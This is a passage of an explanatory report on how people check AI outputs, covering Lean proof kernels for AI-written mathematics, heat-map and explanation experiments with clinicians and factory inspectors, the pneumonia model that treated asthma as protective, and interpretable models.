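The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with immediate advice and explanations, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have decided better without the AI. As Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, the designs also made people less likely to follow the AI's correct suggestions. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so staff might well look for ways around them. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, whereas Cau and Spano found tentative signs of the opposite pattern for this trait with local explanations.

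A delay that is harmless in a nutrition quiz can be disruptive at work. Thirty seconds on each of 100 alarms adds up to 50 minutes of a nurse's shift. Forcing designs also don't make a wrong answer easier to recognise. They give people time to use what they already know, which helps mainly if they know enough to catch the error.

### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe its design, in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks proofs from untrusted sources.

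An author states a theorem in Lean's formal language and then writes a proof. Other programs may fill in routine steps, or an AI may write the whole proof. Lean expands the result into elementary steps, and its kernel checks that each one follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems it has already accepted. If a single step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. If an author shows that x = −3 but uses x = 3 a few pages later, a human reader could easily miss the change, but the kernel would reject the later step. The kernel uses no information about who wrote the proof, how they found it or how often they have been right before.

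On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two needed. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Lean would have rejected a formal version of the faulty argument.

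The withdrawals don't show how many other errors the manuscripts without code contain. Finding one requires a specialist willing to read closely, and OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such work is hard to establish without expert review.

Readers of the October manuscripts had very little other evidence. They could not examine the model, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions just ten summaries of its reasoning. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so fewer than one in ten led to a published result. That rate doesn't show whether a particular manuscript is correct, and readers don't need it for a theorem with a complete Lean proof.

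Nobody has to read a formal proof to check it. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, runs to 13 million lines. The Xena post describes a first attempt to check it that ran out of memory, and a successful one after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores. The check took a lot of computing power, but it did not depend on a person's patience or judgement.

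Trust in a formal proof depends on the kernel, the program that checks it, and the kernel can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Lean accepted an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to a missing check in the kernel. An older version of an independent kernel also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving the bug report.

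Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check the same proof with several programs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Anthropic's Claude models, under close human supervision, wrote one of them, con-leche, along with a proof that its checking rules cannot lead to a contradiction. That proof assumes that a standard set theory is consistent, and errors could still enter through the software that turns con-leche into a running program. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. They could rely on one AI-written program to check another AI's work because the mathematical consistency of the checker's rules had itself been proved.

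### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

What remains for people is to decide whether the theorem in the code is the theorem they care about. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can't settle this. The Xena post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody will be able to prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the statement had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem.

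Such gaps occur in practice. Among 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could wrongly assume that the code verified the proof of the conjecture.

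A mathematician who knows Lean can usually read the statement easily, but some statements take much more work. One recent project needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard mathematical library to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The statement of another AI-written result, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since wrong definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

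A written proof that accompanies a Lean proof needs to be checked separately. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI can change an argument while translating it into Lean. They found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved if the formal statement is right, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written argument can't assume that Lean has checked it.

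### Where direct checking stops

When people can check an output directly, they need neither an explanation of the model nor a record of its performance. For example, a person who sees that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall doesn't need to know anything about the AI that drew it. Formal proofs make this kind of verification possible even for results that no person could check by hand.

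The method also works for software if someone can write down exactly what a program should do. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that translated zlib, a widely used file compression library, into Lean and then proved the translation correct for every possible input, whereas a test suite covers only the inputs it contains. A proof is still limited to the properties someone specified, so a program proved to return every file intact could run too slowly to be useful. The Xena post describes opening Anthropic's 13 million lines in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete files even if its mathematics were perfect.

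Checking outputs does not cover some other oversight tasks. A university deciding whether to pay for a proof-writing system will want to know how often it succeeds. A developer whose model keeps producing invalid proofs learns from the kernel which step failed, but not what in the model causes such errors. Mathematicians usually also want to know why a theorem is true, and OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding major results AI produces.

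A sepsis alarm has no counterpart to the kernel that checks a formal proof, because nobody can write a rule that determines, from the data available when the alarm sounds, whether the patient will develop sepsis. The same is true of loan decisions and predictions of reoffending, so overseers of these systems have to rely on performance evidence, explanations or both. In other tasks, a person can check part of the answer if something shows them where to look. A radiologist can examine an area that an AI has marked on an X-ray and may see at once that it is harmless, but the mark doesn't help them find a tumour elsewhere in the image.

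## Heat maps for X-ray reading and factory inspection

A heat map shows a doctor where to look, and it might also expose a faulty model by colouring parts of an X-ray that have nothing to do with the diagnosis. A similar idea underlies US guidance that developers of medical software should let clinicians review a model's reasoning. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment testing whether hospital staff would notice a faulty model this way.

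### Hospital clinicians and a deliberately biased model

The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They worked online through nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely the patient was to have each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways.

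MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that participants saw the first two vignettes without AI to set a baseline, the next six with a model's estimates, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps with the model's estimates.

Three of the six AI vignettes used a reasonably accurate standard model, and the other three used a model with a fault the researchers had built in. The trial's registration, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three versions of the faulty model. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over. Another gave a high likelihood of heart failure to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third gave a high likelihood of COPD for every X-ray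 that had gone through a certain image filter. Each participant saw only one of these faults, and the faulty model's estimates for the other two conditions matched the standard model's.

Real models can acquire such faults from their training data. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives the example of hospital records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on those records could learn that being female lowers the risk.

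The heat maps were meant to reveal the faults. For example, in patients over 80 they highlighted low bone density, which is common in old age but not a sign of pneumonia. Jabbour told MDedge that the team considered these maps obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

| AI support | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
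| **Standard model** | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| **Standard model with heat maps** | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| **Biased model with heat maps** | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, participants who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval is too wide to rule out a useful benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would have recovered less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost because of the biased model.

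The faults mainly lowered clinicians' specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom they correctly judge not to have it. This fits how the researchers built the faults, since each one made the model report a disease too often. Clinicians who trusted the model diagnosed conditions their patients didn't have.

The experiment differed from hospital work. Participants answered a web survey, were younger than clinicians in general, and saw a biased model only three times, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern. They also weren't radiologists, who might have understood the maps better.

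### Circuit boards and lung lesions

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* that heat maps helped professionals in two inspection tasks. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of printed circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing or wrong component. The workers averaged 13.8 years of experience and had about ten seconds per image. An AI scored each board from 0 to 100, and workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. One randomly chosen group also saw a heat map showing where each board differed from a faultless one.

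In the second task, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions (abnormal spots that may be cancerous) in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one lesion. The radiologists saw the same kind of score as in the first task, again with or without a heat map.

Because most items in both tasks were normal, the researchers measured balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of normal items judged normal + share of abnormal items judged abnormal)

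A worker who approved every board would be right about 86% of them but would have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced accuracy** | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| **Defects or lesions found** | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| **Right AI outputs followed** | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
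| **Wrong AI outputs overruled** | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heat maps improved balanced accuracy by 7.7 points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3), without slowing people down in either task. In the factory, the AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, which was higher than that of workers without maps, but 73.1% of the workers with maps did better than the AI.

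The radiologists found the same share of lesions with or without maps, so they improved only on the X-rays without lesions. The averages imply that they wrongly reported a lesion in about 14 of these 43 X-rays when they had only the score, and in about 10 when they also had a map. The maps would spare some healthy patients a needless CT scan but would not help find more cancers.

Senoner and colleagues attribute the improvement to experts with maps following the AI more often when it was right and overruling it more often when it was wrong. Both were true in the factory, but radiologists with maps overruled 50.8% of wrong outputs, compared with 57.7% for those without.

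Neither figure for wrong outputs is very reliable, because the AI made few mistakes. Its detection rate and balanced accuracy imply that it was wrong on five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Workers with maps made about ten more correct decisions than workers without them on the 195 boards where the AI was right, and about 0.5 more on the five where it was wrong. In both tasks, nearly all of the benefit came from reducing underreliance, and the experiment provides little evidence on whether heat maps help experts catch an AI's errors.

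### Boxes and typical images in chest X-ray reading

Other explanations for X-rays don't use colour. In 2024 Prinster and colleagues compared two of these in an experiment with 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right about six patients and wrong about two.

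Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested condition with a note saying the AI had found the two images similar. Three radiologists on the research team had prepared both kinds by hand. There was no real model behind the explanations, so their faithfulness to one could not be tested.

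| Physicians' diagnostic accuracy | With a box | With a typical image |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advice right** | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| **AI advice wrong** | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians made more correct diagnoses with boxes when the AI's advice was right. When it was wrong, they got about three in four diagnoses wrong with either explanation, and the small difference could easily be chance. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises the result as better accuracy with local explanations, but omits that the improvement appeared only with correct advice.

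One of the widest gaps was for a patient with a rib fracture. When the AI correctly reported the fracture, 64% of physicians shown a box gave the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those shown a typical image from another patient. A fracture is easy to miss on a chest X-ray, and a box shows where to look.

Physicians shown boxes also came to agree with the AI more quickly, whether its advice was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues call this "reliance without verification". Boxes saved time too, but perhaps partly because physicians checked less. The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either type of explanation was better than none.

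### Possible reasons for the different results

Much of the contrast between Jabbour's experiment and Senoner's comes from how often the AI was right. In Senoner's, the radiologists' AI was right on 90% of the X-rays, and radiologists who saw only its score rejected more than a quarter of its right answers. Agreeing with it more often would by itself have raised their accuracy, as in the early experiments with very accurate AIs. In Jabbour's, a biased model made the predictions in half of the AI vignettes, and agreeing with its biased predictions led to errors.

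Explanations in words can have the same effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overruled did not change significantly, at 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

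Senoner and colleagues also suggest that the biased heat maps in Jabbour's experiment may have made participants distrust the good ones, which could explain why heat maps added only 1.5 points with the standard model. This is conjecture, and it is hard to reconcile with the large losses participants suffered because they kept trusting the biased model.

Factory workers with maps also overruled almost every wrong output, which a higher rate of agreement can't explain. It probably matters whether the map points to something the user can inspect. If a map highlights an empty spot on a circuit board, a worker can see at once whether a component is missing, much as a highlighted route lets a person check a maze. But no single spot on an X-ray settles whether a patient has pneumonia or heart failure, because doctors combine the image with the patient's history and laboratory results.

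Two further findings support this explanation. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers who had no background in electronics, heat maps still improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, so people apparently need little training to use a map that points to a visible defect. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* interviewed radiologists about a system that judges how far a cancer has spread. One kind of explanation let them verify individual lesions and find local errors, but not judge how the system had combined the lesions into a stage. Still, no experiment has randomly varied whether a heat map points to something a person can check while keeping the rest of the task the same.

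Jabbour's team tested whether a visible fault in the heat map is enough to warn clinicians, and in their experiment it wasn't. It is less certain why participants missed the warning. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand what the explanation means. A clinician who has seen few heat maps may not know what a good one looks like.

Doctors may also have learned from ordinary heat maps to ignore odd colouring. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a 2022 comparison in which seven widely used heat map methods were worse than human experts at locating ten common findings on chest X-rays. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, seven radiologists complained of "very broad and generic" highlights and of colour in the wrong places. If maps often highlight the wrong areas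 when a model is right, a misplaced highlight is weak evidence that the model is wrong. Nobody has tested whether Jabbour's participants had learned to ignore odd colouring in this way.

Expertise is the remaining candidate, and the evidence on it is mixed. Experts seem to resist wrong advice better. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with the help of explanations, some written by a language model. The explanations increased automation bias among the lay people, while experienced physicians were less swayed by incorrect advice.

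This resilience has limits. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly, down from 79.7%. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

But experts don't necessarily benefit more from explanations. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians benefited most, while experienced ones did not benefit significantly. The biased model might have done less harm if Jabbour had recruited radiologists, but the heat maps might not have helped them more.

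### Clinicians' preferences and their accuracy

Clinicians generally say they want explanations. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. The physicians gave the best ratings to a box on the image combined with a written report. Half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses they were shown with explanations.

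In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five patients, the participants saw explanations in the form of feature attributions, counterfactuals and if-then rules. All three increased their trust in the model and their sense of understanding it, and attributions did so most. Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize attributions.

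That recommendation goes further than the evidence. The model rated all five patients as high-risk, and an expert had confirmed that clinicians would too. Participants therefore never saw an explanation for a clearly wrong prediction, so the study can't show whether seeing one would have lowered their trust. It also didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions.

Studies that measure decisions are less favourable to heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated a common type of heat map highly for clarity and trust. It also includes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The last gain was not statistically significant, and some of it could have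 come from another look at the scan, since the heat map always came last.

Health care studies as a whole are more positive, though many don't isolate the explanation's effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported clearer outputs and more accurate diagnoses, but 22 found that some formats took more mental effort or made clinicians rely on the AI too much. Some studies are in both groups, since one format can help in a study where another does harm.

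Clinicians also misjudge their own reliance. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* notes that clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice and follow it anyway. The physicians in Prinster's study rated boxes and typical images as about equally useful, although boxes made a clear difference to their accuracy when the advice was right. A hospital can learn whether staff will use an explanation by asking which one they like, but to learn whether the explanation makes their decisions safer, it has to measure those decisions separately for right and wrong AI outputs.

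### The dispute over post hoc explanations in medicine

Before these experiments, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam had argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that explanations were unlikely to help doctors decide about individual patients. They wrote that thorough validation, at the hospital that developed a model and at others, is a more direct way to achieve the trust, transparent decisions and reduced bias that supporters expected from explanations. They advised against making explanations a condition for clinical use.

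They object that a doctor who sees colour over part of a lung has to guess which feature there affected the model's output, and will tend to assume it was one a doctor would look for. Other critics object that post hoc explanations only approximate what a model does. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, so nobody would need the original.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) accepts that these explanations are approximations but argues that they can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons don't match how they reached their judgements. An approximate explanation can also help users predict how a model's output would change with its input, as Wang and Yin found in one experiment.

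These arguments show that an unfaithful explanation can be useful, which fits the evidence from mazes. Whether heat maps help doctors is an empirical question, and Hatherley and colleagues rely heavily on Senoner's experiment to answer it. They cite the 4.7-point gain, which is sound evidence that heat maps can improve radiologists' performance. They also quote the statement that experts with maps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, and use it to argue that maps help clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones. The radiologists' results don't support that argument, because those with maps overruled fewer wrong predictions.

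Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations help clinicians justify their decisions, especially when combined with information about who built the system, how the developers tried to avoid bias and how reliable it has proved. This is reasonable, but much of the justification then comes from performance evidence. To reduce the risk of overreliance, they recommend safeguards such as making doctors commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Jabbour's participants had no such safeguard, so we can't tell from the experiment how well heat maps would work with one.

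A different defence limits the criticism to images. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, agree that because a single pixel has no meaning, a doctor can't know whether a model recognises the same thing in a highlighted area as they do. But they argue that entries in a patient's record are meaningful, so if an explanation names body mass index and blood glucose as the main reasons for a prediction, a clinician can consider whether those reasons make sense.

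In Jabbour's experiment, an explanation that named body mass index as the reason for a heart failure estimate would have been harder to misread than colours on an X-ray. But it might not have made clinicians suspicious, because obesity does increase the risk of heart failure. To recognise the fault, they would have had to know that the model gave every obese patient a high estimate, regardless of the rest of their record.

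Cinà and colleagues also reject the idea that we must choose between explanation and validation. They support clinical trials, but point out that trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients and can soon be out of date. An explanation might reveal that a model is medically implausible before anyone spends money on a trial. They respond to the argument that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows by saying that hospitals let only trained specialists operate radiography machines, because some tools can fail in ways the user has to understand.

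Much of this defence concerns developers and evaluators rather than a doctor with one patient, and on their use of explanations the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi's team accepts that explanations can be useful for studying a model in general. Jabbour recommends careful validation to find biased behaviour before a hospital starts using a model.

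Validation alone would probably have been enough to catch the pneumonia model's fault. If somebody had thought to divide the patients by age, a table of false alarms by age group would have shown the fault immediately, without any explanation of how the model works. The COPD model's fault would be harder to catch, because few evaluators would think to compare X-rays by the image filter applied to them. If a developer checked several hundred of its heat maps and found the colour in the wrong place every time, they would have a reason to investigate that a clinician with three vignettes did not.

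## A pneumonia risk model that treated asthma as protective

Comparing a model's errors across groups of patients only works if the records reveal those errors. In the 1990s, American researchers built pneumonia risk models whose most dangerous mistake appeared correct when checked against patient records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the researchers found the mistake and applies newer methods to the same data.

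The team wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which could safely recover at home, where treatment is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the data, which covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals. Each record listed 46 features, such as age, breathing rate, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma. It also showed whether the patient died in hospital, as about 11% did. A model would predict each new patient's risk of death, and doctors would admit those at high risk.

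Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but the team also tried a program that learns if-then rules. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The rule described the records correctly because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than average. A doctor who followed the rule would have sent home the patients who most needed that care.

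The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they couldn't read the networks to find other errors. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, the networks might have treated pregnancy as protective too. The team therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate model that gives each feature a weight. It also treated asthma as protective, but the team could see and change that weight.

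### Why the test data could not reveal the fault

The team trained the models on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Asthma patients in both groups had received the same intensive care, and few of them died. The models therefore learned from the training data to give asthma patients a low risk, which counted as a good prediction on the test data. A model without the asthma rule would have scored worse. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this as a common problem with test data.

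Breaking the results down by group could have exposed the biased pneumonia model in Jabbour's experiment, but it would not have helped here because the predicted and actual death rates for asthma patients would have agreed. Testing the models at other hospitals would not have helped either if those hospitals also sent asthma patients to intensive care.

The records answered a different question from the one doctors had. A model trained on them estimates

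P(death | patient's features, usual hospital care)

but a doctor who is thinking of sending a patient home needs

P(death | patient's features, treatment at home)

and the records included nobody who had stayed at home. The researchers knew this. Cooper and colleagues state the assumption they had to make, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, make the same assumption and planned to check it with data that included outpatients. The asthma rule revealed a group of patients for whom it was false.

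### A worked example

The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among the patients a model rated low-risk. One set of rules that Ambrosino and colleagues tested met this target. It rated 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died. The invented figures below have similar proportions but show asthma patients separately.

| Group | Patients | Deaths in the records, with everyone in hospital | Deaths if doctors follow the model |
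|---|---|---|---|
| **Asthma, rated low-risk** | 500 | 5 (1%) | 50 (10%) |
| **No asthma, rated low-risk** | 3,000 | 30 (1%) | 30 (1%) |
| **Rated high-risk** | 6,500 | 1,040 (16%) | 1,040 (16%) |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 1,075 | 1,120 |

In the records, 35 of the 3,500 low-risk patients died, so the model meets the 1% target. Once doctors follow its advice, the asthma patients lose their intensive care and 50 of them die instead of 5. The death rate among low-risk patients rises to 2.3%.

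Suppose a researcher corrects the model so that it rates every asthma patient high-risk. This prevents the 45 extra deaths, but the corrected model looks worse on the test data. It sends 500 fewer patients home, and the death rate among those it does send home is still 1%. It also makes 490 fewer correct predictions, because 495 of the 500 asthma patients survived in hospital. Anyone comparing the two models only by their test results would therefore choose the original, despite the extra deaths it would cause.

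### Generalized additive models

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that was as readable as logistic regression but more accurate. They used a generalized additive model (GAM), which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve that converts one feature's value into points. In logistic regression every curve has to be a straight line, but in a GAM the curve for age can stay flat until 50, rise slowly until 66 and then climb steeply.

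A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a total of −2.2 points. Being under 50 subtracts 0.27 points, which lowers the risk to about 8%, while being 86 adds 0.35 and raises it to about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises the risk from 10% to at least 23%. A doctor can judge each curve separately, because the points for one feature don't depend on the patient's other features. A fuller version of the model also includes terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. For the pneumonia data, it used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

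Caruana and colleagues compared these models with random forests and boosted trees, which combine too many decision trees for anyone to read. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model assigns a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In a second task, the models predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

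| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| **GAM** | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| **GAM with pairs** | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| **Random forest** | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| **Boosted trees** | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The GAMs matched or beat the opaque models. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk on this work, reports that the pneumonia model was also as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. But the differences are small, and the pneumonia scores come from the same records that made the asthma rule look accurate. The model for the second task had more than 4,000 terms. Nobody is likely to study all of them, so Caruana and colleagues suggest showing doctors the terms that matter most for each patient.

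The pneumonia GAM had learned that asthma lowers risk. Its curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, two patterns the original team had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

Repairing such a fault is harder than finding it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that gives asthma patients an average risk, and notes that their true risk may be higher. The correct risk can't be estimated from the records, because they contain no asthma patients who stayed at home. Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model might not work either, because the curves for related features would change and the model might then treat wheezing as protective.

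### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models wherever possible. When the data consist of meaningful features, as medical and criminal records do, these models are often about as accurate as opaque ones. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 inputs. A model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from a Florida county. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

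Rudin explains this by arguing that limited data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. The pneumonia study fits this pattern. Cooper and colleagues compared eight kinds of model, some of which used all 46 features and one only six. When the models picked out equal shares of patients as likely survivors, their error rates were within one percentage point of each other. But Rudin concedes that finding a simple and accurate model can take a lot of computing and expertise.

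Rudin suggests a rule that nobody may use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. This rule wouldn't settle the hospital's choice of a sepsis alarm, because the opaque program catches more cases than the readable score. A weaker proposal would still help the hospital by requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are. The hospital would then know how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a readable model.

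One objection to Rudin is that readable models are sometimes less accurate, as the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* notes. This is a particular problem with images, because a GAM would need a curve for each pixel and a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin points to neural networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, such as a bird's head with the head of a known sparrow. They were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on, though harder to train. A reader can see which two heads the network matched, but not what made them similar. For text, Rudin describes a project that used data including written trouble tickets to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The project's most accurate models were simple ones with meaningful features. Readable models can therefore draw on text, but none comes close to today's language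 models at writing it or answering questions about it.

### Faults that readers miss

Another objection is that people may look at a readable model and still overlook its faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model simply added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw these weights, while others saw only the predictions. Some saw a version that used six more features but made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments.

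In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature model's weights were better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. Participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices had the same result. In the third, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer made a difference.

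Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, they warned some of the 800 participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

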